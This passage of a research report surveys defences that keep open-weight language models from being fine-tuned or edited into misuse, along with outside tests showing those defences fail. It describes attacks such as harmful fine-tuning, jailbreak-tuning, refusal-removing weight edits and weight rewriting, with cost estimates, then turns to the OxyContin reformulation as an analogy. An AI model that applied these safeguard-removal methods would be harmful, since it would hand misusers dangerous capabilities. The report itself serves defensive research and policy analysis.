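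where ℓ_stability is the loss on harmless text, ℓ_noise measures how far the model's activity on harmful text is from random noise, and ℓ_ascent is the loss on harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training makes that last loss larger.

The noise term was essential. The researchers fine-tuned several versions of Llama 2 7B on 10,000 harmful examples at the largest of three step sizes. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the undefended model reached 0.73 and a version trained without the noise term reached 0.77, but the version trained with the full method reached only 0.12, with little change in general ability.

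The depth of the changes seems to explain much of this. Without the noise term, the defence mainly altered the last layers, whereas representation noising altered layers throughout the model. When the researchers froze the first ten layers during the defence, so that only later layers could change, the protection disappeared.

This protection is still narrow. Rosati and colleagues report that larger step sizes and more data can defeat it. Switching to a different collection of harmful questions can also break it, and that requires no technical skill. A real attacker is unlikely to use the same collection as the developer.

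### Leaving the knowledge out

The methods so far all start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. Filtering the training data, by contrast, has to happen before the long first round of training, so a developer can't apply it to a finished model without starting again.

When O'Brien, Casper and colleagues wrote *Deep Ignorance*, large developers had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had published precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. The researchers wanted a model with no specialised knowledge relevant to biological weapons, so they filtered its training data in two stages. In the first, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on dangerous biology, and a program searched every training document for those terms. More than 90% of documents passed this stage and needed no further check. In the second,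 any document with at least two of the terms could go to a small classifier, which judged from the content whether it was about dangerous biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more terms, which was 8.4% of the main training set. This was deliberately excessive, since a document can mention two pathogens without being useful to a terrorist. A developer of a commercial model might not want to lose so much biology text.

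They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. On general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, the filtered models did as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text. On questions about dangerous biology, the filtered models did no better than chance when they judged each possible answer separately. Ordinary multiple-choice questions were a less reliable test, since a model could have scored 46% on the original set by always picking the longest answer. The researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

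To attack the filtered models, the researchers fine-tuned them on about 300 million tokens of text on dangerous biology, for up to 10,000 steps. The models' resistance was still substantial, lasting more than ten times as long as that of the best defences applied after training. Fine-tuning can also undo a defence by accident. Training on Wikipedia articles restored no dangerous knowledge to the filtered models, but it rapidly undid circuit breaking, a defence that trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on harmful text.

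The researchers don't consider 10,000 steps a large number. Anyone who can run 100 steps can leave the program running longer, so they think the main obstacle will be finding good training material. An attempt to strengthen the defence by teaching the model false biology also failed, and often made the model score better on dangerous topics.

The team also tested what happens when a misuser pastes the missing facts into the prompt. They generated 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, which required expert knowledge to answer without the abstracts. When the prompt included the right abstract, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped this, but none of their defences worked when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and gave it a helpful abstract.

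How serious this is depends on what the misuser can find and understand. As *Deep Ignorance* points out, somebody who can find the right passage could read it himself, so the model adds little. But a novice may not understand the passage, and a model that explains it would help him. On the other hand, human experts search the web for specialist answers better than novices do, as Casper and colleagues note. If the same is true of models, a model without specialist knowledge would still be less helpful, even with a search engine, than a model with it. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

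### Filtering word by word

Removing whole documents from the training data wastes useful text and can miss unwanted content scattered through other documents. When OpenAI trained GPT-2 on English web pages in 2019, the model learned some basic French from phrases scattered through them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. In one version, they replaced unwanted tokens with a blank marker. In another, the model could read the unwanted tokens as context but was not trained to predict them.

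The models had at most 1.8 billion weights, too few to show truly dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. The largest model trained with medical tokens blanked out predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Removing whole documents was less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th of the computing power. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced their knowledge of biology but didn't affect other subjects.

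The figure of 7,000 does not mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times the effort. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they caught up with the unfiltered one. The version with blanked-out tokens needed 13 times as much text as a model defended by a leading unlearning method, which trains a finished model to forget. Filtering whole documents raised the requirement only 1.5 times. Larger models also caught up using a smaller fraction of their original training compute. That fraction fell with size for both filtering and unlearning, though more slowly for filtering, so a developer can't assume that a large model will be as well protected as a small one.

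Token filtering made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions, even though a model ignorant of a subject might be expected to have trouble recognising what to refuse. After refusal training, the model with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. A model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that models learn to refuse whatever looks unlike their training data. If they are right, a developer could combine token filtering with refusal training, but would struggle to make the model treat two filtered subjects differently.

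*DETER* (2026) uses the excluded material, rather than discarding it, to try to make the model harder to fine-tune on that subject later. It does this during the first round of training, when the model acquires its knowledge, and so applies the idea behind TAR at an earlier stage.

Developers have also filtered the training data of models that work with biological sequences rather than language. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans. It also reports that the developers of ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins. How well such models resist tampering, and how this changes with model size, was still an open question when work on the paper began.

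### Knowledge that can be left out, and skills that can't

A filter works on documents or words, so it suits dangers that depend on particular pieces of text, such as advanced virology. The facts of advanced virology are precise and appear in a small share of documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't easily work them out. *Deep Ignorance* proposes that this is why the effects of filtering last for scientific knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity, which need no particular knowledge. The team also tested another group's models, which were trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune than unfiltered models.

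The same reasoning probably extends to much of the specialised chemistry behind chemical weapons, but it applies only to knowledge. Carrying out an attack may also require planning, troubleshooting and the use of other software, which multiple-choice tests don't measure.

Hacking depends far more on general skill. A developer could try to filter out facts such as the details of a known flaw in a particular program, but the skill of finding new flaws is hard to separate from the skill of fixing them. TAR's cybersecurity result comes from multiple-choice questions, and a model that fails those might still be able to write a working attack. Rosati and colleagues wanted to test representation noising on malicious code, but gave up because the models did not refuse to write it even before any tampering.

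Fraud and propaganda are even harder to filter out, because there is no body of dangerous text for the developer to remove. A phishing email can be an ordinary email with a malicious link, so a model that can write to customers for a bank can also write to victims in the bank's name. For these uses, the developer can only make the model's refusals harder to remove, and this is where TAR achieved the least.

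Even for factual knowledge, removing the obvious documents may not be enough, because language models can sometimes combine hints from many harmless texts into a conclusion that none of them states. Casper and colleagues list two open questions: whether a dangerous ability could emerge this way from data that has passed a filter, and how much data it would take.

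## How well do the defences hold, and what does it cost to break them?

Most published results on tamper resistance come from the people who built the defence and chose the attacks to test it against. Researchers who test somebody else's defence usually find it weaker than its builders reported.

### The same attacks on 21 models

The broadest of these outside tests is TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues. Each earlier defence came with its own attacks and measures of harm, so nobody could compare them properly. TamperBench runs the same nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. Five of these are versions of Llama 3 8B with a defence added, tested using weights that the defences' developers had published.

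Six of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful examples. Two use only harmless examples, as an honest customer might, and one disturbs the model's internal activity while it runs. Badly chosen attack settings, such as the step size, can make a weak defence look strong, so the researchers had a search program try 40 combinations for each pairing of model and attack. They kept the combination that made the model most harmful without reducing its score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, by more than 10%. A real attacker can search in the same way and needs only one combination that works.

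The harmfulness score is StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1. A second language model checks whether each answer to a harmful request is a refusal and rates how specific and convincing it is. Refusals score 0, and detailed, convincing answers score close to 1. A vague answer scores low even if the model agreed to help, so StrongREJECT is a stricter test than counting refusals. A convincing answer can be wrong, so a high score doesn't prove that the instructions would work.

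The most effective attack on each of the 21 models produced a score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. For 14 of the 21 models, the most effective attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model to comply with a particular kind of jailbreak prompt. Jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.84 across the models and plain fine-tuning on harmful examples averaged 0.82, so an attacker who knows only the simplest method does almost as well.

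The published defences made little difference. Llama 3 8B reached 0.88 without a defence and 0.87 with one called CRL. TAR, which rehearses attacks during training, did better, with a worst case 0.12 below the undefended model's. But the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model and roughly 10% for guessing. Some of the loss came from formatting, because 22% of the model's replies didn't give the letter of an answer as instructed, but a more lenient grader raised its score only to 24%.

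The result for TAR also depends on which judge does the scoring. Hossain and colleagues repeated the scoring with a small model trained to imitate the first judge. Across the malicious attacks, the TAR model then averaged 0.41, against 0.76 for the undefended model. TAR may therefore reduce harm by more than the main result suggests, but few developers would accept the loss in general ability.

The researchers also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models with 8 billion weights. On the two models already trained to follow instructions, four of the defences left average harmfulness under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended level. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, and the attacked models still averaged at least 0.70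 for harmfulness.

Some of these defences were designed for a weaker attacker, so Hossain and colleagues tested an attack limited to 64 steps, with harmful examples making up only 2% of the data. After they tuned the defences for this attack, one called Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model and from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. A company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers can enforce limits like these, but the publisher of an open-weight model can't. Against the full attack, the same tuned defences left harmfulness at 0.82 or more.

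Larger models did not resist tampering better. In a smaller trial with only 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version. But TamperBench's evidence on larger models is limited, because most of the models it tests have 8 billion weights or fewer. It also tests defences that preserve refusals, so its poor results do not apply to data filtering.

### Why developers and outsiders get different results

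Casper and colleagues report that developers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that no defence has withstood more than several hundred training steps in outside tests. Part of this gap may come from the difference in units. One step usually processes several examples, so 300 steps with 16 examples each amount to 4,800 examples.

The rest of the gap is real, and researchers have known about it for some time. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined several defences meant to survive fine-tuning and warned against relying too much on such methods in their current state. They advised developers to claim protection only against attackers they had defined precisely and tested against thoroughly.

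Tamirisa and colleagues state in their abstract that attackers cannot remove TAR's safeguards even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. But two outside groups, including Qi and Wei's, found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency. *Deep Ignorance* left TAR out of its comparison with data filtering because of these findings, and because its team considered the method expensive and delicate.

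Defences that try to remove knowledge from a finished model have done no better. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods of this kind, which suggests that the methods hid the knowledge rather than removing it.

Even a careful, honest developer can overestimate a defence, because the failure of one attack doesn't show that others would fail. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges this limit in its own tests and expects a better attacker to break its defence. Developers stop testing at some point because they have a paper to finish, but attackers can keep trying for as long as the model file is online.

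New defences with better reported results continue to appear. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that its method, PATCHER, continues to outperform other defences as attacks get longer. Its tests include attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it, which makes them more demanding than many earlier developers' tests. But the developers ran these tests themselves, and TAR's record is a good reason to wait for independent ones.

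### Attacks that skip fine-tuning

A defence against fine-tuning only helps if the misuser has to fine-tune. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested TAR and SEAM (which tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model) against two well-known attacks that involve no training. One edits the model directly to weaken its tendency to refuse. The other, called prefilling, writes the start of the model's reply.

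Prefilling did little to the larger models, but the editing attack was much more effective. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered before and after the edit, on three standard sets of requests.

| Set of requests | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13 → 85 | 2 → 73 | 5 → 26 |
| AdvBench | 5 → 97 | 0 → 96 | 4 → 62 |
| HarmBench | 7 → 97 | 1 → 93 | 29 → 33 |

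These figures somewhat favour the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues made 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. But with only ten versions, picked in advance, the rates for SEAM were still 70%, 96% and 93%.

The figures for TAR are less certain. In another of the researchers' experiments, its rate on HarmBench was 77% rather than 33%, and in a later one with a different set-up, its rate on BeaverTails was 83% rather than 26%. TAR probably offers some protection against this attack, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

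This is displacement from one method to another within a single model. Fine-tuning on harmful examples triggers SEAM's defence, but the edit doesn't, because it involves no such training. The misuser also loses little capability by switching methods. After the edit, the SEAM model scored 61.5% on MMLU, an easier relative of MMLU-Pro, compared with 63.0% before. The cost of breaking a model is the cost of the cheapest method that works, so it may not rise even if a defence makes fine-tuning a thousand times more expensive.

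A second study, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, reached a similar conclusion after testing three open-weight models, including one with a self-destructive safeguard and one whose developers had built safety into its first round of training. Attacks through prompts and attacks on the models' internal activity substantially increased harmful answers. The study recommends that developers test against both kinds of attack, and against changes to the weights, before releasing a model.

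Kuo and colleagues propose a repair, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). It uses TAR's idea of rehearsal but rehearses the editing attack instead of fine-tuning. On a small Gemma model with no other defence, ART cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 49%. Adding it to SEAM cut the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR cut the rate from 76% to 55%.

ART is weak against fine-tuning, whereas the defences it repairs are weak against editing. On Llama 3.1 8B, ART alone reduced the editing attack's success rate from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning succeeded about 77% of the time with or without it. Combining ART with TAR brought the success rate down to 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for editing. This was the best combination found, but an attacker who could choose the method would still get an answer to two requests in three. ART also made the Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up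 from none.

Data filtering holds up better here, because editing away a refusal only releases knowledge the model already has, and a filtered model has little dangerous knowledge to release. When the *Deep Ignorance* team attacked their filtered models' internal activity, the models did surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, but not when they had to judge each answer separately. The researchers suspect that the attack had taught the models tricks for multiple-choice tests. The easy way around filtering is to paste the missing facts into the prompt, but the misuser has to be able to find them.

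### What ordinary users lose

Defences also make a model less useful to people who use it honestly. In Kuo and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.0% on MMLU without an added defence, 63.0% with SEAM and 47.4% with TAR. Both defences also raised the share of harmless instructions the model refused, from 0.1% to less than 3%. On a smaller model with one billion weights, TAR raised that share from 0.5% to 5.4%.

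SEAM's developers had reported a loss of less than one point on a different model and different tests. Kuo and colleagues trained SEAM on the data that TAR's developers had used, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Even so, a five-point loss is a lot to ask of a developer whose competitors release their models without the defence. According to Casper and colleagues, methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to greatly reduce a model's general knowledge and fluency.

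Filtering seems to be the exception. The unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model averaged 56.1% on four general tests, and the most strictly filtered one averaged 55.5%. A milder filter gave 57.9%, so differences of this size are probably noise. However, these models were not competitive with other open models of their size, and the filter removed some material that honest biologists would want.

### From steps to dollars

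Developers can report how many training steps a defence resists, but that number doesn't measure the money, time and skill a misuser needs to break it. It makes sense to estimate these for data filtering, since it has the strongest published results.

The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* ran for 10,000 steps, which took about 17 hours on two of Nvidia's H200 chips, or 34 chip-hours. That would cost about $200 at $6 per chip-hour, or about $100 at $3. So $200 is a reasonable rough estimate of the computing cost of undoing the best-documented defence on a model with 7 billion weights, though there are reasons to think it too low and others to think it too high.

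The $200 figure may be too low because it is the price of an attack that ended with the filtered models still showing substantial resistance. The attack also used a ready-made collection of scientific papers. *Deep Ignorance* reports that the collection and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggests that good material for an attack could cost a misuser tens of thousands of dollars, plus expert help. If so, computing would be the smallest part of the cost. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether training material is a real bottleneck, and nobody seems to have measured how much less effective an attack is with cheaper material.

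A later outside test suggests that it may be too high. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) begins by showing mathematically that a model can contain no information about a subject and still learn it immediately. The simplest example is a model with one weight, a, which answers a question x (either 1 or −1) with a × x. The right answer is x. If the developer releases the model with a = 0, it always answers 0, so its answers carry no information about x. The loss is ½(a − 1)², so the gradient at a = 0 is −1, and one gradient descent step of size 1 moves a to exactly 1, after which the model answers every question correctly.

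Real models are far more complicated, so the researchers also attacked the *Deep Ignorance* models. They first rewrote the filtered model's weights in a mathematically equivalent form, which leaves every answer unchanged but affects how fast the model learns. After 293 steps of fine-tuning, the filtered model answered 69.3% of the training questions correctly, compared with 68.9% for the unfiltered model, whose weights were not rewritten. Without the rewriting, the filtered model reached only 58.5%. If each step cost the same as in the longer attack, the 293 steps would cost about $6.

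Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect" once an attacker can do this. Their results support a weaker conclusion, because accuracy on the training questions partly measures memorisation. On questions the models had not trained on, the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0% and the unfiltered one 60.0%. The experiment had three runs per model, and the researchers restrict one of their conclusions to those runs and that length of attack. Even so, the experiment is enough to make $200 an unsafe figure to rely on, particularly when deciding whether to release a dangerous model.

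Of the things an attacker needs to break a defence, skill is the hardest to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* singles out highly motivated malicious actors as a concern, and these actors need less and less skill because AI agents can now do much of the programming that fine-tuning requires.

### A barrier that lasts three years

Computing gets cheaper, so a barrier that is high enough on the day of release may not be high enough later. Suppose a developer wants removal to cost at least $10,000 for three years, perhaps to give governments time to prepare other protections. If costs fall by a factor of d each year, the resistance needed on the day of release is

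$10,000 × d³

The research group Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.4-fold a year. With d = 1.4, the developer needs about $27,000 of resistance today. Epoch AI also estimates that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given quality about threefold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives d = 4.2, which raises the requirement to about $740,000. The $200 estimate is too low by a factor of about 140 in the first case and 3,700 in the second.

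The faster rate is probably too pessimistic for this purpose. Much of the threefold improvement comes from designing and training new models more efficiently, which doesn't directly help a misuser working with a fixed model file released years ago. Cheaper hardware does help him. But attack methods also improve, and they do so in jumps. If Rosati and colleagues' rewriting works as well as they think, it made the attack on filtered models many times cheaper overnight, which no smooth annual rate would have predicted.

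The choice of $10,000 also matters, because that sum would put off a curious student and many small-time criminals but would be a minor expense for someone who can pay for a laboratory, materials and helpers to make a biological weapon.

### How the cost changes with the size of the model

The $200 estimate is for a small model, and the most dangerous open-weight models may be a hundred times larger. One simple way to extend the estimate is a power law:

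C = C₀ × (N / N₀)ᵏ

Here C₀ is the known cost of breaking a model with N₀ weights, C is the cost for one with N weights, and k describes how fast the cost grows with size. If k is 0, size doesn't affect the cost. If k is 1, a model ten times larger costs ten times as much to break, and if k is 2, a hundred times as much. The table shows how large k would have to be for the $10,000 barrier to last three years, starting either from $200 at 7 billion weights or from a hypothetical defence that costs $10,000 to break at that size.

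| Cost at 7 billion weights | Yearly fall in costs | k needed at 70 billion | k needed at 700 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1.4-fold | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| $200 | 4.2-fold | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| $10,000 | 1.4-fold | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| $10,000 | 4.2-fold | 1.9 | 0.9 |

A value of 1 for k is a sensible starting guess. The computing needed for each step grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so k would be 1 if a large model took as many steps to break as a small one. With that value, today's filtering would fall just short of the target for a model with 700 billion weights at the slower rate of decline, and far short for one with 70 billion.

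Nobody knows the value of k for a strong defence, but for ordinary refusals it is probably below 1. *Badllama 3* put the computing cost of removing them at under $0.50 for an 8-billion-weight Llama and under $2.50 for the 70-billion-weight version. Five times the cost for almost nine times the size implies a k of about 0.7, though both prices are upper limits.

The evidence on filtering is mixed. In Rathi and Radford's tests, larger models relearned a filtered subject with a smaller share of their original training compute. This is still compatible with a k above 1. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so training compute grows faster than the number of weights, and a shrinking share of it can still be a growing amount. In any case, their models were hundreds of times smaller than one with 700 billion weights.

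The most encouraging result is from *DETER*, which suppresses a subject, in this case medicine, during the first round of training. The computing needed to undo the suppression rose more than fivefold from the smallest model to the largest, and the method's advantage over filtering individual tokens also grew. An unlearning method applied after training showed no such trend, and at the largest size, undoing DETER took nearly fourteen times as much fine-tuning as undoing the unlearning. These results come from the method's developers. It would matter more for an outside group to find the same trend in larger models than for someone to improve the defences again in models with 7 billion weights.

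Large models may also be easier to break than the formula implies, because they learn more from each example and are better at working out missing facts from related ones. A filter is effective only to the extent that the model can't work out the facts it removes.

### The ceiling

Tse and colleagues say tamper-resistant training aims to make removing a model's safeguards more like full retraining than like a few steps of fine-tuning. Making removal more expensive than full retraining would add no protection, because a misuser with enough money would train his own model instead.

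*Deep Ignorance* reports that training one of its models from scratch took about 15,632 chip-hours, while the longest attack took 34 on slightly different chips, or about 0.2% as much computing. At $6 per chip-hour, training costs about $94,000. Even a perfect defence on this model could not have imposed a higher computing cost than that, because an attacker could train a new model instead. After three years, this ceiling would be about $34,000 if costs fell 1.4-fold a year, but only about $1,300 if they fell 4.2-fold. The faster rate is appropriate here because someone who trains a new model benefits from better designs. At that rate, no defence on a model this small could keep the computing cost above $10,000 for three years.

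Frontier models cost far more to train, so their ceiling is much higher. But the practical ceiling may be well below the full training cost, because a misuser who wants help with one subject doesn't need a model with unrelated abilities, such as writing poetry or speaking many languages.

A second ceiling will usually be lower still. This one is an inference from the logic of displacement, not a published finding. A misuser doesn't have to choose between breaking the hardened model and training his own. He can also use something else, and he will do so as soon as it is the cheaper way to get what he wants. The barrier he actually faces is

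min(C, T, S)

where C is the cost of breaking the hardened model, T is the cost of training an equivalent one, and S is the cost of the cheapest acceptable substitute, including whatever he loses because the substitute is worse.

Suppose that C is $50,000 and T is $5 million, but another developer offers an equally good model whose ordinary refusals anyone can remove for $3. The barrier is then $3, and raising C to $500,000 would not change it. If instead the only substitute is a weaker model that would cost the misuser an extra $2,000 in time and failed attempts, raising C from $200 makes his project harder only until C reaches $2,000.

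S varies from person to person because it depends on which models each person finds acceptable. A fraudster who needs passable emails will accept almost any model, so S is close to zero for him and tamper resistance can add very little. Someone who needs expert help with a pathogen may find only a few models good enough, and if all of them are hard to break, S could be large.

S can also fall overnight to the cost of a download if someone publicly posts a copy of the stripped model. A $10,000 barrier therefore fails if even one person is willing to pay $10,000 and share the result, and that person could be a hobbyist who objects to refusals on principle and doesn't want to harm anyone.

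## What happened when OxyContin was made hard to crush?

There is little data on which substitutes people choose when an AI model is hard to misuse. The evidence on OxyContin is far better, because American agencies record drug shipments, addiction treatment and deaths, and regularly survey the public about drug use.

### The old pill and the new one

Purdue Pharma began selling OxyContin in 1996. Its active ingredient is oxycodone, an opioid similar to morphine that doctors had used since 1917. Each pill released the drug slowly to relieve pain for up to 12 hours, so it held a lot of oxycodone, between 10 and 80 milligrams, compared with 2.5 to 10 in Percocet, another oxycodone painkiller. The slow release worked only if the patient swallowed the pill whole. Someone who crushed it and snorted or injected the powder got the full dose at once, with a more intense high and a greater risk of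 addiction and fatal overdose.

The original label wrongly stated that OxyContin had a lower potential for abuse, and Purdue based its marketing on that claim. In 2007 the company pleaded guilty to misleading people about the risk of addiction and settled for about $600 million. OxyContin still brought in more than $3 billion in 2010.

In April 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved an abuse-deterrent formulation of OxyContin. It contained the same drug and cost the same, but it turned gummy when crushed instead of becoming a fine powder. As Evans, Lieber and Power report in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (2018), Purdue stopped shipping the old pill on 5 August 2010, without public notice, and shipped only the new one from 9 August. Pharmacies kept selling their existing stock. The old pill still made up 7.4% of OxyContin prescriptions in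 January 2011, but only 0.6% by December.

The switch was unusually well suited to studying displacement. When police seize a drug, other dealers can make up the shortfall, so it is hard to see how users would have responded to a shortage. Purdue was the only legal maker of OxyContin and replaced it everywhere at once, so nobody else could supply the old version, and what happened next depended largely on users. Patients could still swallow the new pill as before, and so could people who misused OxyContin by taking too many.

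### What users said they did

For *Abuse-Deterrent Formulations and the Prescription Opioid Abuse Epidemic in the United States*, Cicero and Ellis (2015) surveyed 10,784 people who entered treatment for opioid addiction between January 2009 and June 2014. In the first half of 2009, 45.1% of them had misused OxyContin in the past month. This fell to 26.0% by the second half of 2012 but then levelled off, and was 26.7% in the first half of 2014.

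In 2014 the researchers questioned a smaller group in more detail. The 153 people in it who had misused the original pill described the effect of the new one as follows:

| Response to the new pill | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced OxyContin with other drugs | 51 | 33% |
| Continued to use OxyContin | 51 | 33% |
| Had not used OxyContin enough to change | 46 | 30% |
| Stopped using drugs altogether | 5 | 3% |

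Of the 51 who replaced OxyContin, 37 gave answers the researchers could classify, and 26 of those 37 (70%) named heroin. Those 26 people were only 17% of the 153. Seventeen of the 26 said heroin was cheaper and easier to get than other opioids, and ten wanted a stronger high.

Cicero and Ellis also looked at why so much misuse of OxyContin remained. Among 88 people who had misused both versions, 38 had switched from mainly snorting or injecting to mainly swallowing. Another 20 had mainly swallowed the old pill and did the same with the new one. The remaining 30 had got around the new design and still snorted or injected the drug. The safeguard partly worked for the 38 who switched, since swallowing is less dangerous than snorting or injecting.

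The FDA's outside advisers came to a similar view when they reviewed the evidence in September 2020. They voted 20 to 7 that the new pill had meaningfully reduced snorting and injecting, according to Fierce Pharma's *Purdue Pharma's reformulated OxyContin may not curb opioid abuse, FDA panel says*. But The Hospitalist (2020) reported that most of them did not think it had reduced opioid abuse or overdoses overall.

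A sample drawn from treatment centres probably makes displacement look worse than it was. It would have missed anyone who gave up opioids in 2010 without professional help, and was more likely to include people who moved to heroin and became more seriously addicted. Cicero and Ellis acknowledge that their results may not apply to recreational users or to people who don't seek treatment. The detailed questions also went only to volunteers with an internet connection, who had to explain choices they had made up to four years earlier.

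By contrast, Evans and colleagues report that in surveys of the general population from late 2010 to 2014, fewer than 1% of people who had used painkillers recreationally in the past year said they had ever used heroin. Yet 79% of those who had used heroin in the past month had started on painkillers at a younger age than they started on heroin.

### Comparing states

Heroin deaths in the United States changed little between 1999 and 2010. By 2014 they had more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people, while self-reported misuse of OxyContin had fallen by about 40%. These national trends can't show that one change caused the other, because states were also tightening prescription controls at the time, Florida was closing clinics that sold opioids freely, and heroin had been getting cheaper for decades.

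Alpert and colleagues therefore compared states. If the new pill drove people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where many people had been misusing OxyContin. A change that affected the whole country, such as cheaper heroin, should have had a similar effect in states with little OxyContin misuse. A national survey gave them the share of each state's population aged 12 and over that had misused OxyContin in the past year, which they averaged over 2004 to 2009. It ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island. They then estimated

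Y_st = α_s + γ_t + δ_t × Oxy_s + ε_st

Here Y_st is the number of heroin deaths per 100,000 people in state s in year t, and Oxy_s is the state's earlier rate of OxyContin misuse. α_s captures lasting differences between states, γ_t captures changes common to all states in a given year, and ε_st is the unexplained remainder. The important term, δ_t, is the number of additional heroin deaths per 100,000 in year t, compared with 2009, for each extra percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse.

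Before the switch, δ_t was close to zero in every year. States with a lot of OxyContin misuse had about the same rate of heroin deaths as states with little, and the two rates moved together. This makes it more plausible that they would have kept moving together if Purdue had not changed the pill. Instead, δ_t rose in 2011 and kept rising until 2013, the last year of data. OxyContin misuse fell by nearly half in the quarter of states where it had been most common, and rose slightly in the quarter where it had been least common.

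For each percentage point of earlier misuse, a state's misuse rate fell by 0.8 points after the switch, and its heroin deaths rose by 2.5 per 100,000 by 2013. Dividing the second number by the first gives

2.5 / 0.8 ≈ 3.1

additional heroin deaths per 100,000 people for each percentage point of OxyContin misuse that the new pill removed. One percentage point is 1,000 people in every 100,000, so this is roughly three more heroin deaths a year for every thousand fewer people misusing OxyContin. Most states had less than one percentage point of misuse to begin with, so the actual increases were usually smaller than 3.1.

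Alpert and colleagues also estimated how much of the national rise in heroin deaths the new pill explained. The death rate rose by 101% between 2010 and 2013. Using their equation, they predicted a rise of only 21% in a state with no OxyContin misuse, where nobody could switch from OxyContin to heroin. They base their claim that the new pill caused up to 80% of the rise on this difference. But every state had some misuse, so the prediction goes beyond the data. It also assumes that the pill did not contribute to the changes common to all states, which γ_t absorbs.

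### Checking other explanations

Alpert and colleagues controlled for each state's misuse of all prescription painkillers, in case states with a lot of OxyContin misuse simply had worse drug problems in general. The rise in heroin deaths remained linked to OxyContin misuse, and the estimate increased from about 2.5 to 3.6 deaths per 100,000. States with more painkiller misuse in general had, if anything, slightly smaller increases in heroin deaths. This is strong evidence against explanations based on policies that affected all opioids, although critics argue that these studies neglect similar drugs such as generic oxycodone and Opana ER.

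The most serious alternative explanation was Florida's crackdown on its pain clinics. In 2009 a quarter of all oxycodone shipments went to Florida, and people drove from as far away as Ohio to buy pills at the clinics. The crackdown might have sent those buyers to heroin at about the same time as the new OxyContin came out. When Alpert and colleagues left Florida out of the comparison, the estimate rose slightly to 2.7. When they also left out Kentucky and West Virginia, where dealers reportedly sold many of the Florida pills, it fell to 2.2. For the western states alone, which had little connection with the Florida clinics, it was 2.7, though with much more uncertainty.

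Evans and colleagues agree that the crackdown did not start the rise, because its most important measures took effect only in the second half of 2011, but they think it may have added to the rise later. Between August 2010 and the end of 2014, heroin deaths increased 4.5-fold in states whose residents probably used the Florida clinics and 3.5-fold in other states. They estimate that the crackdown explains at most a quarter of the increase in the first group.

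The 3.1 estimate depends on which survey years are used to measure earlier misuse. Alpert and colleagues averaged six years of survey answers. When they used only the 2004–2005 survey, the estimate was 2.7, and with only the 2008–2009 survey it was 1.3 and of borderline statistical significance. They attribute this partly to random error, which is greater in a single survey. That is reasonable, since few people in any one state report misusing OxyContin, but it means the 3.1 figure is less precise than it looks.

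### Finding the month when the trend changed

Annual data can't distinguish a change in August 2010 from one in the following spring. Evans and colleagues used monthly and quarterly data, and let the data select the date. For each possible date c from the beginning of 2009 to the end of 2011, they fitted one curve to the figures before c and another to those after it:

- before c: Y_t = γ + β₁(t − c) + β₂(t − c)²
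- from c onwards: Y_t = γ + α₁(t − c) + α₂(t − c)²

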